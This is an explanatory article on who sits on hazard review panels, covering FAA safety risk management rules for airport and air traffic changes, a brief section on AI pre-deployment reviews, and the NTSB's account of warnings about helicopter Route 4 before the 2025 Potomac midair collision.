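# Who Sits on Hazard Review Panels Before High-Risk Technologies Are Deployed

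## What a hazard review panel does and who sits on it

A hazard review panel is a group of people who work out what could go wrong, and how bad it would be, before an organization makes a risky change. Airports, space agencies, chemical plants, drug regulators and AI developers all use some version of one. The members list the dangers, judge how serious each one is, and propose safeguards. They usually give these findings to someone else, who decides whether the change goes ahead.

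The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, has documented the procedure in unusual detail. It calls the group a safety risk management (SRM) panel, or an SRM team when the members come from several parts of the agency. In its desk reference for airport projects, the FAA (2023) notes that panels usually brainstorm their first list of hazards early in the meeting. Much of the list therefore comes from the members' own knowledge, and it can include only hazards that someone in the room knows about or can look up.

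### A new taxi route in five steps

A hypothetical airport has one runway and long queues for takeoff. Its planning office wants to open a new taxi route. Departing aircraft would leave the main taxiway, pass behind a cargo hangar and come out close to the end of the runway. The pavement is already there, so only the signs, markings and instructions to pilots would change. The planning office is the change proponent, the person or office that wants the change and asks for the review.

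The panel begins by describing the system: the people, equipment, procedures and surroundings that the new route affects, in good weather and bad. It also agrees on a boundary, which the airport and the FAA's project manager propose. The FAA tells airport panels to leave out any hazard that the change does not alter. In its example, a landfill near a departure path attracts wildlife, and the panel leaves it out if a runway repair does not move the path. Setting a boundary saves time, but it depends on an accurate description. The planning office's drawing shows empty pavement behind the hangar, but tug drivers tow aircraft across it every night. If none of those drivers is present, the panel will agree to a boundary that leaves out the crossing traffic.

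Next the panel identifies hazards. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), an order that covers most of the agency, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. A stretch of taxiway that controllers cannot see from the tower is a hazard, and a collision there is one of its possible effects. The FAA reprints an earlier national panel's sample list of hazards for airfield construction, which includes changed airport geometry, complex taxi instructions and controllers' loss of line of sight. The national panel put loss of line of sight in the mildest severity class and rated the risk low, though the FAA warns local panels to rate everything again for local conditions. At the imagined airport, the hangar hides sixty metres of the route from the tower. Any controller who works there could tell the panel this, but the planner's overhead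 drawing doesn't show sight lines.

The third step is to analyze the risk. Severity is how bad an effect would be, likelihood is how often to expect an effect of that severity, and safety risk is the two combined. The panel considers the worst realistic outcome, then milder, more frequent ones. Here the worst is a pilot who misses the last turn, rolls onto the runway and meets a landing aircraft. To estimate how often pilots would miss the turn, the panel needs an error rate and a traffic count. Suppose pilots miss it once in 6,000 departures and 200 aircraft a day use the route. That makes 73,000 departures and about twelve wrong turns a year, or one a month, of which only a small fraction would end in a collision. The tower can supply the traffic count, but the error rate, or the closest estimate available, has to come from pilots who have missed similar turns in the dark.

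The FAA prefers to base such estimates on calculation, then measurement, then expert judgement, which has the widest margin of error because of "human biases and subjective experience". It does not let a panel that relies largely on judgement place an effect in the rarest category, less than once in 1,000 years. A new route has no incident record of its own, so this panel would rely heavily on judgement, and the absence of a pilot would matter more than the loss of one opinion among many.

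In the fourth step, the panel assesses each risk against a threshold by plotting it on a grid of severity and likelihood. Under the FAA's airport procedure, a high risk blocks the proposal until safeguards reduce it, a medium risk is acceptable if someone tracks it, and a low risk needs only a written record. A catastrophic runway collision expected less than once in a hundred years is a medium risk, but it becomes high if a single failure could cause the accident or if one fault could disable several protections together. If only the technician who maintains the airfield's electrical equipment knows that the runway entrance warning lights and the ground radar draw power from the same cable, a panel without that technician could wrongly rate the collision risk as medium.

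People also choose the thresholds. In the airport desk reference, any death is catastrophic, while in the agency-wide order, one or two deaths without the loss of an aircraft are "hazardous", one grade lower. An accident in which a taxiing aircraft killed a single tug driver would therefore get a different grade under each document. When team members come from FAA organizations with different grids, the team uses the FAA's agency-wide grid by default, so the make-up of the team can determine which grid applies.

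Last, the panel chooses controls, which are safeguards that make the effect rarer or less severe. It might propose that controllers give every pilot a separate instruction to stop before the last turn. The members then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that would remain with the control in place. They also check that the control creates no new hazard and does not weaken an existing safeguard. If the residual risk is still too high, they redesign the controls and repeat the analysis. Only the tower supervisor knows that one controller handles both the taxiways and the runway after ten at night, so the extra instruction would fall to someone who is already busy. A panel without the supervisor may well accept the instruction as a safeguard without realizing that it works only during the day.

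### Members, experts and the person who runs the meeting

A stakeholder is a person or organization that a change could affect. At the imagined airport, stakeholders include airlines, controllers, tug drivers, fire crews and passengers, but not all of them necessarily get a seat on the panel. ACI-NA (2019), the trade association of North American airports, illustrates this distinction with a workshop exercise on a runway and taxiway project. The worksheet lists elements of the system, from the construction crew to the public, beside two blank columns. Participants fill in the stakeholder for each element, then decide whether that stakeholder should be a panelist.

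A subject matter expert attends because they know a specific part of the system. In the FAA's airport procedure, these experts inform the panel members but have no vote, and nobody seeks their agreement on whether the change is safe. The same document's glossary describes a panel as a group of experts and stakeholders, so even the FAA uses the term loosely. The technician in the example could attend as such an expert and explain the shared cable, and the members could still vote for "medium." By contrast, an airport safety manager quoted in the trade magazine Airport Improvement (2024) goes round the table so that everyone speaks, and gives everyone a vote.

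A neutral facilitator runs the discussion. The airport normally hires the facilitator for a change it has proposed itself, which puts that neutrality at risk. To limit the risk, the FAA bars airports from using their own staff or the project's consultants, and it advises them to vary their choice so that the same person does not grow used to the same people. The facilitator draws out every relevant view and builds consensus where possible. Members who still disagree put their reasons in writing for the record. Since some members have never sat on a panel, the FAA's *Internal SMS* web page encourages facilitators to use a standard briefing on the process.

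### Analyzing the risk, accepting it and checking the analysis

The panel analyzes the risk, and a responsible manager decides whether to accept the residual risk and go ahead, though people often confuse these jobs. The FAA states explicitly that team members do not make the acceptance decision. A planned change cannot proceed until the manager has signed, and if the change crosses FAA organizations, only the most senior officials of those organizations may accept a high risk. If a hazard already exists, the FAA considers managers who let the operation continue to have accepted its risk, whether or not anyone signed.

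People who did not do the analysis check it independently. The FAA encourages but does not require peer review by outsiders with expertise similar to the panel's, and a regulator may carry out its own assessment of a company's work. An FAA employee who sits on a panel led by an outside company must provide a written disclosure stating that taking part is not an endorsement, and should not concur with anything the panel produces. A company that wants the FAA's agreement must submit the work for review.

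The jobs call for different people. A tug driver belongs in the analysis, but the authority to accept risk on the airport's behalf lies with its director, who has probably never heard of the cable. A reviewer who helped write the hazard list will tend to find it complete. In practice the jobs overlap, even at the FAA. In the airport procedure, the FAA's project manager selects the panel members, may sit on the panel, has the final say on its findings and then sends the document up for signature. A complaint that a review left someone out is therefore hard to assess until the critic says which job that person should have had.

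### Four reasons to give someone a seat

A person can contribute to the analysis itself for any of four reasons. The most obvious is knowledge of the system, which the lighting designer and the technician have in different forms. Pilots and controllers bring daily experience of operating it, including the shortcuts and bad nights that appear in no manual. The tower supervisor is responsible for a safeguard, since the supervisor's staff would have to give the extra instruction. Passengers and tug drivers are the ones who would be hurt.

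The FAA comes close to naming the first three when it tells project managers to choose members for "their technical expertise or operational responsibilities", but it doesn't mention exposure. Its list of groups to consider for an airport panel includes airlines, pilots and the military, but not passengers or people who live nearby. Leaving passengers out is reasonable in that they can't tell the panel anything about sight lines. But exposed people mostly bring a different view of how much harm is tolerable, because they bear the risk of the new taxi route and may care less than the planning office does about shortening the queue.

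In a small workshop one person might meet all four descriptions, but at an airport they apply to different people, so a panel can have many members who fit one description and none who fit another. Lighting engineers, for example, may know a lot but never have taxied an aircraft in rain. People who operate a system every day often want the change, which makes them less useful as reviewers. The FAA warns that a panel whose members all have a vested interest in a proposal may find little or no risk in it.

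A panel can also be too large. The FAA says smaller panels keep their focus and agree sooner, and it suggests no more than one representative from each office or group. Its membership rules are a compromise between coverage and size, and almost any panel will look incomplete to someone. When a review has missed a hazard, a good first question is whether the panel lacked someone who knew the system, had experience operating it, was responsible for a safeguard, or was exposed to the harm. Occasionally all four were represented, and the person who knew about the hazard either kept quiet or lost the argument.

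### Reviews of AI models before release

A pre-deployment review of an AI model is any assessment of its hazards before the developer releases or uses it. Reviewers test what the model can do, for instance whether it could help an untrained person produce a biological weapon. Experts also attack the model to find weaknesses, which is known as red teaming. Some developers have proposed adding a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

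*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares traditional safety engineering, which developed the safety case for older machines, with the frameworks that AI companies had published by late 2024. Traditional safety engineers judge a system in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot, for example, needs limits on its force in a care home, where it may touch frail residents, and a reliable off switch in a factory, where the maintenance worker is at risk. The AI companies' frameworks dealt largely with the capabilities of the model itself and much less with any particular use. McDermid and colleagues also observe that in established industries the developer does much of the analysis, because it requires access to the design, and that independent scrutiny generally increases with the potential for harm.

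Engineers have begun to extend their hazard-analysis methods to AI, but choosing panel members is harder for a general-purpose model than for a taxiway, where the airport can name everyone who drives behind the hangar. Although an AI developer knows its own model well, at release it can name only some of the people who will operate the model, guard against its failures or be harmed by them.

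## Air traffic changes in the United States: the FAA's rules for panel membership

The taxi route was an airport project. A different part of the FAA, the Air Traffic Organization, handles changes to air traffic control itself, such as a shorter gap between landing aircraft or a new site for a tower. Its panels follow the agency-wide order on safety risk management and its own rulebook, the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026). If a question involves several branches of the agency and calls for experts from industry, the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for External Participants* (2024) also applies. These rules are not fully consistent, so an airline pilot can have quite different rights on different FAA panels.

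### Which organizations must attend

The FAA signed the order in September 2023 and gave its branches eighteen months to prepare for it. Under the order, a team "must include representatives from the various organizations that could be affected". This wording could include airlines, but the rest of the order makes that reading unlikely. Teams, unlike panels, always cross FAA organizations, and a later paragraph spells out the duty for "all affected FAA organizations". The FAA "may" ask companies and other bodies outside government for experts, but only after the responsible office has consulted the agency's lawyers. An airline therefore has no clear right to a seat, even if it stands to lose far more from a change than an FAA office that must be represented.

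The order allows one person, rather than a team, to do the analysis if the issue stays within a single organization. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024), companion advice for teams that cross branches, warns that one person's judgment without figures is only an opinion, whereas decision makers can take account of judgments from a team of experts.

The FAA wants a mix of skills on a team, including knowledge of the particular system, engineering and safety. It recommends training in the method but does not require it. Members cannot accept risk, so they have to take the results back to their managers. If branches of the agency cannot settle a disagreement, it should go to an internal safety committee. The FAA also advises offices to look for people who can represent their organization's view and still consider risks outside it, and to balance the personalities on the team.

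### Whether a panel meets at all

The decision to convene a panel for an air traffic change starts with the change proponent. Under the FAA's manual, the proponent first asks whether the proposal could affect the safety of air traffic services. If it could, the proponent describes the system and considers whether the change might introduce a hazard or make an existing one worse. New separation distances, relocated towers and the removal of navigation equipment often need a panel. A short runway closure for maintenance often does not, provided it follows existing procedures and similar closures have caused no trouble. In that case, the proponent records the reasoning in a short document.

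In the simplest cases, the person who wants the change is the first to judge its hazards, possibly before anyone who might disagree has heard of it. The FAA suggests consulting specialists or local staff when the hazards are unclear.

Small local changes can go through an intermediate process, which the FAA calls two-phase local SRM. The change must follow established practice, and the proponent must know of no similar safety problems, local or national. Changes that involve new equipment, redesigned airspace or military air traffic procedures do not qualify. The proponent gathers technical experts, people from other affected facilities and union representatives to describe the system and look for hazards. The group can work by email, and the proponent may lead the discussion after suitable training. If any participant sees a possible hazard, the proponent must take steps to convene a full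 panel.

That same participant can be outvoted on the panel. The difference makes sense because a false alarm at the screening stage only leads to an unnecessary meeting, while missing a hazard at that stage ends the inquiry. But the safeguard works only if the email reaches the person who knows about the problem.

In an emergency, technicians may install a temporary fix to keep a service running before the risk analysis is done. The official who authorized the fix then has thirty days to make sure that the analysis takes place.

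### Who counts as a stakeholder

Once the proponent knows a panel is necessary, the proponent and the facilitator choose the attendees together. The FAA gives them a list of fifteen kinds of people to consider. Many work inside the air traffic system: controllers, maintenance technicians, traffic managers and the staff who developed the change. Others specialize in areas such as human factors (the study of how people perform and make mistakes at work), software, cybersecurity or error data analysis. The list also includes union representatives and what the FAA calls third-party stakeholders, among them pilots, pilot organizations and industry representatives.

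The organizers use a diagram called the 5M model to identify potential panel members. It divides any system into its mission, people, machines, management procedures and "media", meaning the surrounding environment. Listing people who know about each part gives the organizers a reasonable draft of the invitation list.

The manual defines a stakeholder much more narrowly than this list suggests. To the FAA, a stakeholder is an entity that a change could affect "from a safety risk perspective", meaning one that would implement the change, accept the residual risk, carry out safety requirements (new safeguards) or affirm controls (existing safeguards). The FAA introduces these four roles with "i.e.", so they appear to be the whole definition rather than examples.

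Suppose the FAA wants to switch off an old radio beacon that some private pilots use to find an airport in cloud. The technicians who would disconnect it are stakeholders because they would carry out the change, and the air traffic manager is a stakeholder because they would accept the residual risk. Controllers qualify if they would have to guide pilots by radar instead. Engineers who can confirm that satellite navigation works in the area also qualify. Private pilots without satellite receivers, their passengers, and the people who live under the approach path do none of these jobs.

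If the panel decides that everyone landing there must carry a receiver, pilots become stakeholders because they then have a safety requirement to carry out. But a panel writes its safety requirements in the last phase of the analysis, long after the organizers have sent the invitations. An organizer who applies the definition literally therefore has to guess what the panel will recommend before deciding whom to invite.

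The definition's wording therefore leaves out people who only bear the risk. The FAA uses broader definitions elsewhere. The manual's own glossary defines a stakeholder as a group or individual that the outcome affects or that is in some way accountable for it, which includes passengers. The FAA's advice for teams that cross branches explicitly counts "those exposed to harm/damage" as stakeholders, alongside those responsible for safeguards. But in the same advice, the FAA tells offices that organizations accepting or reducing a risk should be more likely to receive a vote, which leaves people who are only exposed to the harm less likely to get one.

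The importance of having passengers on a panel depends on what they would do there. The FAA counts any injury, illness or death as a possible effect of a hazard, so a panel must consider harm to passengers even if none are members. Panel members also do not decide how much risk the public should tolerate, because the FAA has already set that threshold in its risk grid. A passenger who finds the threshold too lax would have had more influence by objecting to the people who drew the grid.

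However, panels often have to judge severity and likelihood and choose which safeguards to propose, and their members' attitudes can influence both tasks. People who bear the risk may also know something useful. The private pilot can say how many local fliers still depend on the beacon, which the technicians may be unable to find out. The FAA partly addresses this by including pilots on its list of people to consider, so the narrow definition probably harms them less than it harms passengers and residents, who are not on the list. Residents who worry about noise are even less likely to be heard, because the manual excludes environmental questions unless they affect the safety of air traffic services.

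### Members, experts and observers

The FAA gives every attendee at a panel meeting a defined role, but only panel members decide how severe and how likely a hazard's effects are. A member must be an FAA employee, a contractor with authority to speak for the agency, or a representative of a body that has a formal agreement with the FAA. Such bodies include the unions that represent FAA staff, and the Department of Defense when a change affects military air traffic procedures or airspace.

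An airline pilot can therefore attend only as a subject matter expert or an observer. As on an airport panel, experts inform the members but do not vote. They may comment on the parts of the written analysis that they know about. A helicopter trade association attended a panel on visual separation in March 2026 in this capacity, according to VAI's *FAA safety risk management panel continues* (2026). The FAA's list of fifteen kinds of people therefore includes some who can only inform the panel's decisions, alongside those who can make them.

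Proponents should not normally be members of panels on their own changes, but they still have considerable influence. The proponent selects or requests a facilitator, works out the scope with them, helps choose the members, decides whether to admit observers and may write up the findings. Some FAA rules limit this influence. The facilitator must be trained and neutral, members review the draft to confirm that it records their discussion correctly, and the official who approves the document cannot have been a member. If a change has large political or financial effects, or causes conflict between parts of the agency, one of the air traffic branch's safety specialists may run the meeting.

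Observers attend to learn how the process works and do not contribute. The most significant observer is the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, the FAA office that supervises the air traffic branch. It must receive notice of every planned panel and may send someone to watch. Staying silent protects the office's independence, because reviewers who help write a hazard list tend to find it complete. It also means that an inspector who notices a missing hazard during the meeting is not supposed to mention it there.

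Controllers and technicians have an advantage over airline pilots because the proponent must follow the FAA's agreements with their unions when choosing attendees. The FAA also tells organizers to notify every facility involved and the staff groups that unions represent there. One union may represent several groups, including controllers, engineers and lawyers, and the panel may need people from more than one. Each group can send several people, but only one acts as a member, and the rest attend as experts or observers. This keeps a large union from outnumbering everyone else but lets it bring the technician who knows the equipment.

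If an invited stakeholder cannot attend, the organizers may go ahead if feasible and send that stakeholder the findings afterwards for comment. But if the missing perspective is critical to the validity of the analysis, the proponent must reschedule. This is hard to judge, because the proponent may not know what the absent stakeholder knows. Someone who reads the findings later can correct a rating but has missed the brainstorming, where their remarks might have led others to think of more hazards.

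### Majority decisions and written dissent

The FAA asks members to aim for unanimity, but it defines consensus as the judgment of a majority. If five members of a nine-person panel rate a risk as medium and four rate it as high, the panel's rating is medium. Here too, a high risk blocks the proposal. If the organizers had invited two more members who agreed with the minority, the panel would have rated the risk as high by six votes to five. Majority rule makes the choice of members matter more than it would if each member had a veto.

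Members who lose the vote can write a dissent, which goes into the panel's document for evaluation by the official who makes the final decision to accept the risk. Experts can also record an "opposing opinion" in an appendix, although the FAA does not require it. Both members and experts must submit their objections before officials begin to sign. A member who argued against a rating but can accept it does not count as a dissenter, though the document should still describe the argument.

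The panel judges only the risk of a change. It may not debate whether the change is suitable or necessary, and it may not redesign the proposal to serve a different purpose. This stops people from reopening a policy dispute in the name of safety. In the beacon example, a member could argue that pilots will need radar guidance or that the risk is too high to accept, but not that the FAA should keep the beacon because it is cheap to run. If the majority finds the risk acceptable with radar guidance, the panel has finished its work, even if every member thinks the change is unnecessary.

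Under the heading "Factors that Jeopardize SRM Panel Results", the FAA gives five brief instructions. Four are about describing the change: define its scope, identify what drives and constrains it, mark its boundaries, and settle the scope before writing requirements. The other is to involve relevant stakeholders. Beyond the four-job definition and the 5M model, the FAA gives organizers little guidance on which stakeholders are relevant.

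That may be enough for one beacon at one airport, where a few phone calls would identify everyone relevant. It is less likely to be enough for a change that affects airlines, manufacturers, airports and the military at once. The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science and engineering, found in 2024 that methods are lacking for changes that affect many stakeholders. Panel size is also a practical difficulty. The FAA considers a second facilitator especially helpful when there are more than twelve attendees, and a panel with one person of each kind on the FAA's list would have fifteen.

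### Experts from outside government

In its guidance for external participants, the FAA acknowledges that outsiders may have expertise the agency lacks and data on daily operations that its own employees cannot see. It calls their participation on its teams "often essential". The guidance covers teams working under the agency-wide order. It treats only people from outside government as external, so FAA contractors and staff from other federal agencies do not count.

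An outside expert must sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part. The FAA explains in the invitation that it wants each person's individual advice, not the advice of a group, and the organizers repeat this at the opening meeting. For most of the analysis, outsiders do much the same work as everyone else, helping to describe the system, identify hazards and judge severity and likelihood. If the team cannot agree on a risk and takes a vote, outsiders may vote only if the office in charge has decided in advance to allow it. Each organization gets one vote, however many people it sends.

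The rules change when the team turns to safeguards. Suppose one of these teams were reviewing the beacon. Industry would carry out a recommendation that flight schools replace their old receivers, so everyone would discuss it and agree on the wording, although the FAA would not track whether the schools complied. The FAA would carry out a recommendation to keep the beacon running for two more winters, so only FAA members would discuss it while the outsiders listened. The facilitators would then ask each outsider for a view and record it for the FAA to consider, but the outsiders could not vote.

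The whole team then meets again to estimate the residual risk, assuming that everyone will carry out the recommendations. Outsiders may comment individually on the final report, which the FAA may publish. Only FAA members may submit a written opinion, including a dissent, on a recommendation or decision for the agency.

Outsiders therefore have more influence over how the team assesses risks than over what the FAA commits to do about them. For example, an airline's safety manager might persuade the team that a risk is high, but the FAA members could still choose a weak safeguard. The manager's objection would appear in the record as one person's input. Depending on its terms, the non-disclosure agreement might also make it difficult for the manager to explain the objection elsewhere.

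On a panel within the air traffic branch, the same safety manager could not vote on severity or likelihood under the FAA's manual, but could attach a written opposing opinion to the panel's findings. Neither set of rules lets an outside expert both vote on the risk and formally dissent from the FAA's response to it. An organization that the FAA invites to a meeting would benefit from asking which rules apply before it decides whom to send.

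### Whether advisory-committee law explains the limits

The restrictions seem odd because the FAA considers outsiders essential, but federal law probably explains some of them. Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has governed many of the groups that advise the government. It generally applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a committee with at least one member who is not a federal employee or official, according to Marchsteiner's overview for Congress, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Such committees must meet requirements for transparency, balanced membership and open meetings. The FAA's web page *Advisory and Rulemaking Committees* gives a definition that covers a "panel" from which the government obtains advice or recommendations. A hazard team that includes an airline pilot comes close to fitting that definition.

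The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists an exception to the law for groups whose attendees give individual advice to federal officials. An FAA order on committees makes a similar distinction. The law would apply to regular meetings with a group that supplies a consensus view, but not to a one-time meeting to hear attendees' individual views.

The guidance for external participants follows this line closely, telling them that the FAA wants their individual input and is not seeking "group advice or consensus recommendations". The split between the two kinds of safeguard is also consistent with the law, which concerns advice to the government. The FAA therefore has little legal reason to keep outsiders from agreeing on what flight schools should do, but good reason to keep them out of any joint recommendation to the agency itself. The agency's lawyers also commented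 twice on the draft in the weeks before publication.

Still, this is an inference, because the FAA never names the Act in the guidance and refers only to "legal/statutory issues". The Act also does not account for several of the rules. The limit of one vote per organization applies to the FAA's own branches too, so it probably exists to keep large delegations from dominating. Non-disclosure agreements have more to do with protecting data, which the FAA mentions separately. Letting outsiders vote on the level of risk would also be strange if the aim were to avoid every appearance of a group judgment. The FAA may regard a risk rating as analysis rather than advice, but it does not say so.

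If the inference is right, a law that requires balanced membership and open meetings gives the FAA a reason to keep its hazard teams in a form to which neither requirement applies. The agency gets the experts' knowledge quickly and in confidence, but the drawback is that the experts don't make joint recommendations about what it should do. The FAA could set up a formal advisory committee to get such recommendations. It would then have to balance the membership and open the meetings, which would be difficult for a team that gathers for a few days to examine confidential safety data.

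## Airspace decisions at Washington and Newark: how operators' warnings were handled

The FAA's rules on who sits on a panel matter only if someone convenes one. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Controllers in the airport's tower said they had been asking the FAA for years to move the helicopter route where the collision happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent a year on the case. Its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), covers who raised the danger and what happened to their proposals.

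### A helicopter route beneath an approach path

Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac, across the water from the airport, at no more than 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 cross the same bank. A helicopter at 200 feet directly over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glide path. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew farther out over the water, and the FAA's chart set no limit on how far out it could go. Army standards allowed pilots to fly up to 100 feet above or below their intended altitude, so a pilot could meet the standard and still close the whole gap.

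On the night of the accident, a controller needed more space between arrivals and asked the jet's crew to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. The helicopter's instructor pilot said twice that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot keeps clear of another aircraft by eye. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, testimony to Congress by NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, reports the board's view that he had probably picked up a local habit of replying before he had found the airplane. The helicopter was at about 278 feet when the two aircraft collided.

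The FAA published its first chart of the Washington helicopter routes in 1986, and their basic layout changed little afterwards. Meanwhile, airline operations handled by the tower rose by about two thirds, from 175,224 in 1991 to 294,312 in 2024. No single year's growth would have looked like a change that called for a panel, so a process that starts when someone proposes a change can easily miss a hazard that grows this slowly. FAA officials told the NTSB that an existing safety issue can also start the process, but someone with authority must first accept that the issue exists.

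### What each group knew about Route 4

The controllers and Army pilots who used this airspace every day understood it differently. The tower's operations manager testified that most of his controllers knew that Route 4 did not, by itself, keep helicopters the required distance from runway 33 traffic. Army pilots generally believed they would have enough clearance if they stayed at or below 200 feet. One pilot told investigators that a conflict there had "never even crossed his mind"; he had flown the route about two hundred times and had met traffic landing on runway 33 fewer than ten times.

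Army pilots had little reason to doubt that the helicopter route would protect them, because controllers usually told helicopters to wait when an airplane was landing on runway 33, although no written procedure required controllers to do so. Police and medical helicopter operators did not expect the route to protect them, and their own procedures barred them from flying beneath an airplane on final approach. Investigators interviewed four pilots from PSA, the airline that operated the jet. Two of them knew nothing about the helicopter routes, which did not appear on the charts airline pilots use for landing.

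An Army pilot and a tower controller who talked in person would probably have discovered their disagreement quickly. They had chances to meet, since the controllers invited helicopter pilots to visit the tower and the commander of a local police aviation unit organized a quarterly gathering for civilian crews, military crews and tower staff. But as Homendy told Congress, the airport had no formal process through which the FAA and the operators could share information about conflicts between helicopters and airplanes. Under the FAA's order on local hazards, only managers and union representatives from its own air traffic facilities assessed those hazards.

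### Close calls in the data

The FAA also had radar records of how close the aircraft came. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings at the airport. According to the NTSB, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in that period. In 85 of those events, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically, a rate of about two a month, or one for every 11,000 takeoffs and landings.

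These figures come from radar alone and don't show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight, so some of the 15,214 events were probably routine passes under visual separation. The ratio of one in 11,000 can also understate the risk to a flight crossing Route 4, because it averages over all 944,179 operations, most of which never used runway 33. That runway took only about 4% of arrivals between 2018 and 2024, according to an earlier urgent report, the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025).

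Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that orders the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The system does not issue these orders to an airplane descending below 900 feet, and airplanes cross Route 4 far lower than that. Between February 2020 and February 2025, flights near the airport received 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7. An analyst who relied on this rate would have found little wrong at the place where the collision happened.

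An automated FAA tool picked out risky encounters from radar tracks and sent them to reviewers. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. Homendy attributes this to the reviews being subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter pilot with permission to use visual separation might have passed close beneath an airliner without breaking any rules.

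An FAA order made regional air traffic directors responsible for reviewing each helicopter chart every year. When the NTSB asked for records of these reviews for the Washington chart, the FAA could not supply any. The board found no evidence that anyone was doing the reviews, which it said would have been an opportunity to identify the danger. The missing records do not prove that no review took place.

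### The working group and its proposals

The controllers who asked for changes belonged to a helicopter working group they had set up in the tower in 2013. In May of that year, a military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. The group proposed moving the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport eastward, away from the runway 33 approach and over an interstate highway. Former members told investigators that the proposal came up again in later years.

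The group had no formal standing or mission statement, and it met when a problem came up. Its membership is unclear. Homendy describes it as made up of tower controllers, but the police aviation commander told investigators that he and his pilots had taken part for many years. The NTSB's press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) includes helicopter operators among those whose recommendations the FAA did not act on. People who knew the airspace could evidently talk in the group, but it had no power to change a chart. Only the manager of an air traffic facility could start a revision, and only a regional director could approve it.

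It is harder to establish who turned down the proposal to move Route 4. One former member said the group had given the proposal to the tower's manager at the time, but said he knew of no action or formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay because of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or the answers, so this account relies on the memories of people who had made the proposal. In its analysis, the board says in one place that the FAA rejected the proposal and in another that members got no explanation from senior management. The proposal may have lapsed without a formal decision.

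The group's next major proposal is better documented. In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots where collisions were more likely. It had chosen them by reviewing encounters flagged by the automated tool. One was the point where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA office that produces the charts received the request in 2023 and refused it. The office's manager testified that hotspots concern movement on the ground and are "not within the VFR aeronautical chart specification", the standard for charts used by pilots flying by sight. Her office applied the standard correctly, and it had no evident responsibility for judging the collision risk.

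Others besides the working group also raised concerns. A retired FAA specialist who spent nine months inspecting the tower as a contractor told its manager he was worried about conflicts with the helicopter routes. In 2023 the regional approach control center, which lines up arrivals for the tower, asked for a lower limit on landings per hour. The center's manager said the request went no higher because it was "too political". In both cases, as with Route 4, a manager heard the concern and had no evident duty to convene anyone to examine it.

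### Whether a panel ever met

The working group convened one safety risk management panel, in 2021, to review changes to the helicopter operating zones after the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, had studied complaints about helicopter noise. The group then proposed new zone boundaries in the same package as the hotspots, and the FAA adopted the boundaries. The NTSB's account of the group's work mentions no panel on moving Route 4. It also doesn't list the members of the 2021 panel, so it doesn't show whether anyone was missing.

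The available evidence suggests that no panel met to review the hazard on Route 4. The people who knew about the hazard had described it and proposed a remedy, but nobody with authority had to rate the risk and sign for it. By the FAA's own reasoning, the managers who let the route continue had accepted its risk anyway. This limits what the accident can teach about panel membership, because there is no list of hazards to correct. A panel that lacked a member would still have produced a list, a rating and a signature, and a later reader could see who was absent and ask that person what the panel missed.

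A panel would also have needed the right members. The FAA's order on helicopter charts required a task force to plan a new chart and discuss later revisions, with members from local air traffic control, the FAA's district office, the military, law enforcement and helicopter operators. The order did not mention airlines, even though Route 4 ran beneath their approach path to runway 33. A task force that followed the order could have met without anyone who knew how busy a jet's crew is in the last minute before landing there.

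Inviting national organizations might not have solved the problem. The controllers' union told the NTSB that its reviews of voluntary safety reports had not identified a raised risk of midair collision at the airport. The airline pilots' union said it knew of none from safety data, and PSA had not identified one either. A delegate from any of these bodies could have told a panel in good faith that the data showed nothing unusual. The controllers who had drawn up the hotspots knew of the risk, so it would have mattered which controller represented the union.

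A well-chosen panel would have had little trouble rating a collision with an airliner as catastrophic, but its members would have argued about likelihood, because the radar counts and the collision-avoidance figures supported different conclusions. They would also have heard a serious case for keeping the route. In its urgent report of March 2025, the NTSB called Route 4 a vital corridor for police, Coast Guard and continuity-of-government flights, and warned that making helicopters wait adds to controllers' work. It still recommended closing the stretch beside the airport whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, and giving helicopters an alternative route. Only about one arrival or departure in twenty used that runway, so the restriction, which a panel could have proposed in 2013, would have applied fairly rarely.

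Staff who sat on a review panel might not have spoken freely. Controllers did say they felt comfortable using the FAA's voluntary reporting system, and they filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But some air traffic staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would not talk to investigators until her retirement was final.

The lack of a panel was one of several failures. The probable cause statement in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's placement of the route so close to an approach path. It then cites the FAA's failure to review the routes regularly and act on recommendations, and the system's heavy reliance on visual separation. It also lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the workload in the tower, where one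 controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. A panel might have addressed the route's placement and perhaps the reliance on visual separation. It would have been less likely to catch the altimeter errors unless someone from the Army had raised them.

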